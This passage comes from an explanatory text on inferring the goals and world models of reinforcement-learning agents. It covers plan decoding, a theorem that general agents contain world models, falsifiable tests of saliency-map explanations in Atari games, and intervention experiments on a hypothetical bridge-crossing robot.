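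The researchers used another decoder to look for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in about 7% of cases from the activations before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but much less than in Sokoban. When the researchers swapped in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model changed its moves only if they replaced the activations in all layers at once. The decoded maps and plans therefore show what information the network contains, but it remains uncertain how the network uses it.

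### When an agent must contain a model of its world

Researchers found the Sokoban plans by studying one network in detail. *General agents contain world models* instead proves that every agent of a certain kind must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design. The agent must accept goals as input, including sequences of up to n subgoals and choices between such sequences. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with a limited error:

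$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a series of choices. At the fork, we could ask a robot to cross the bridge 100 times and signal with its first move whether it will aim for at most k falls or more than k. A competent robot will signal whichever is more likely. If we repeat the question for different values of k, its choice will switch at around k = 20, which gives a risk of falling of about 0.2 per crossing. If the robot achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 steps, the formula limits the error to about 0.06. With only 11 steps, the error could be as large as 0.2, which would make the estimate almost useless.

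The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state, that the rules of the environment never change, and that every state can be reached from every other, so someone would have to put the robot back at the fork after each fall. It does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because they can act perfectly without their choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Even far-sighted agents may not have learned about very rare events. However, the method may work under weaker conditions than the proof requires. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model was low even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

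This result doesn't contradict value ambiguity, the finding that identical Q-values can correspond to different expected futures. That finding concerns one table of Q-values for one task, whereas the theorem relies on the agent's answers to many different questions. The ordinary fork robot can't answer any of them, because it has only ever had one task. The theorem also recovers only the environment's probabilities, which we would still have to combine with the agent's policy to find out which future the agent will bring about.

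The theorem, in its main form, also does not recover false beliefs, because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. *General agents contain world models* also describes a version in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The same questions then recover that model, including its mistakes. If a robot could pursue many goals but had learned from the ten unlucky crossings, the questions would recover its estimate of three falls in ten.

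The theorem's main limitation for explaining intentions is that it takes the goals as given. It uses an agent's policy and goals to find its model of the world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and a model to find the goals. If we ask an agent to fetch a coin and it runs to the end of the level instead, it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions for the goal of fetching the coin. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information in the world model, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

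### Turning an explanation into a hypothesis

An explanation is much easier to check if it predicts something that could turn out to be false. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers rarely test their explanations this way. They collected 46 claims about agents from papers that used saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

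They propose that researchers put such claims into a standard form:

$$\{\text{concept}\}\text{ is salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the agent has learned }\{\text{representation}\}\text{, resulting in }\{\text{behaviour}\}$$

People often say that agents playing *Breakout*, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The usual claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball there. If this is true, the tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the game itself, rather than just its image, so that every test situation was one the game could display. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location, decreasing when they moved the bricks to the left and increasing when they moved them to the right.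 This removes the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the agent doesn't aim at them, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

They tested two more claims in *Amidar*, a game in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was salient almost all the time, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Altering the score did make the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the score's salience stayed much the same, so it gave little indication of how much the score mattered. Nearby enemies also seemed to the researchers to be more salient than distant ones. Measurements showed no substantial relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies closer or further away made hardly any difference.

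The same form works for explanations that don't involve saliency maps. "The robot takes the long road to avoid a fall" becomes "the robot has learned to recognise the bridge as dangerous, so it takes whichever route avoids it". We can test this claim by swapping the routes and checking whether the robot still avoids the bridge.

### Tests for an ascribed intention

For the robot with a camera, which trained with the long road and its puddle on the right, these changes would help to tell three possible purposes apart:

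| Change | If it avoids falls | If it turns right | If it follows wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long road | Long road | Long road |
| Swap the routes, including the puddle | Long road | Bridge | Long road |
| Move the puddle to the foot of the bridge | Long road | Long road | Bridge |
| Put rails on the bridge | Bridge | Long road | Long road |

No single change separates all three, but any two changes together do. We have to write down the predictions before seeing the results, because someone who adjusts the purpose after every result can make it fit anything. The last row also needs care, since a robot that avoids falls may stay on the long road because it doesn't know what rails do.

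Many goals fit any finite set of trips, so the next test is to intervene on the network. If some activations track the bridge's position, engineers could replace them with activations from the swapped layout while the camera still shows the original one. A robot that avoids the bridge should then turn left, while one that only turns right should not change course. Engineers should compare the result with random edits of the same size, since these made the Sokoban agent take the long way round in about three cases out of ten. They should also use naturally occurring activations, as Mini and colleagues did by taking them from other mazes, because an extreme value can show that part of the network can steer the agent without showing that it normally does. If an edit has no effect, the network may still represent the goal, because it can store the same information in several places.

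Finally, we can check the explanation method on agents whose goals we know. Langosco and colleagues did this for a formula that judges whether a path τ came from an agent with a goal or from a mere "device", a policy that nobody has optimised for anything. The probability of the path under the first hypothesis is an average over all the rewards R the agent might be pursuing, weighted by how likely each was beforehand:

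$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

A similar sum gives the probability that a device is an agent. On a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square, the formula correctly identified a policy that kept going to the goal's old position as an agent, with a probability of 0.9999. It gave a probability of only 0.07 to a policy that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere, which was correctly judged not to be an agent. The sum quickly becomes impossible to calculate for larger problems, and the prior probability of each goal is hard to specify.

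Exact values similarly exposed HRA's wrong components in Cliffworld. But we can't treat the training reward as the agent's goal. For a fairer test, we could train one robot with the long road always on the right and another with the sides swapped at random, using the same rewards for both. We would then swap the routes to confirm that the first had learned to turn right and the second to look for the long road. A method that still explained both robots' turns in the original layout as avoiding a fall would fail the test, however well that explanation fitted the trips it was based on.
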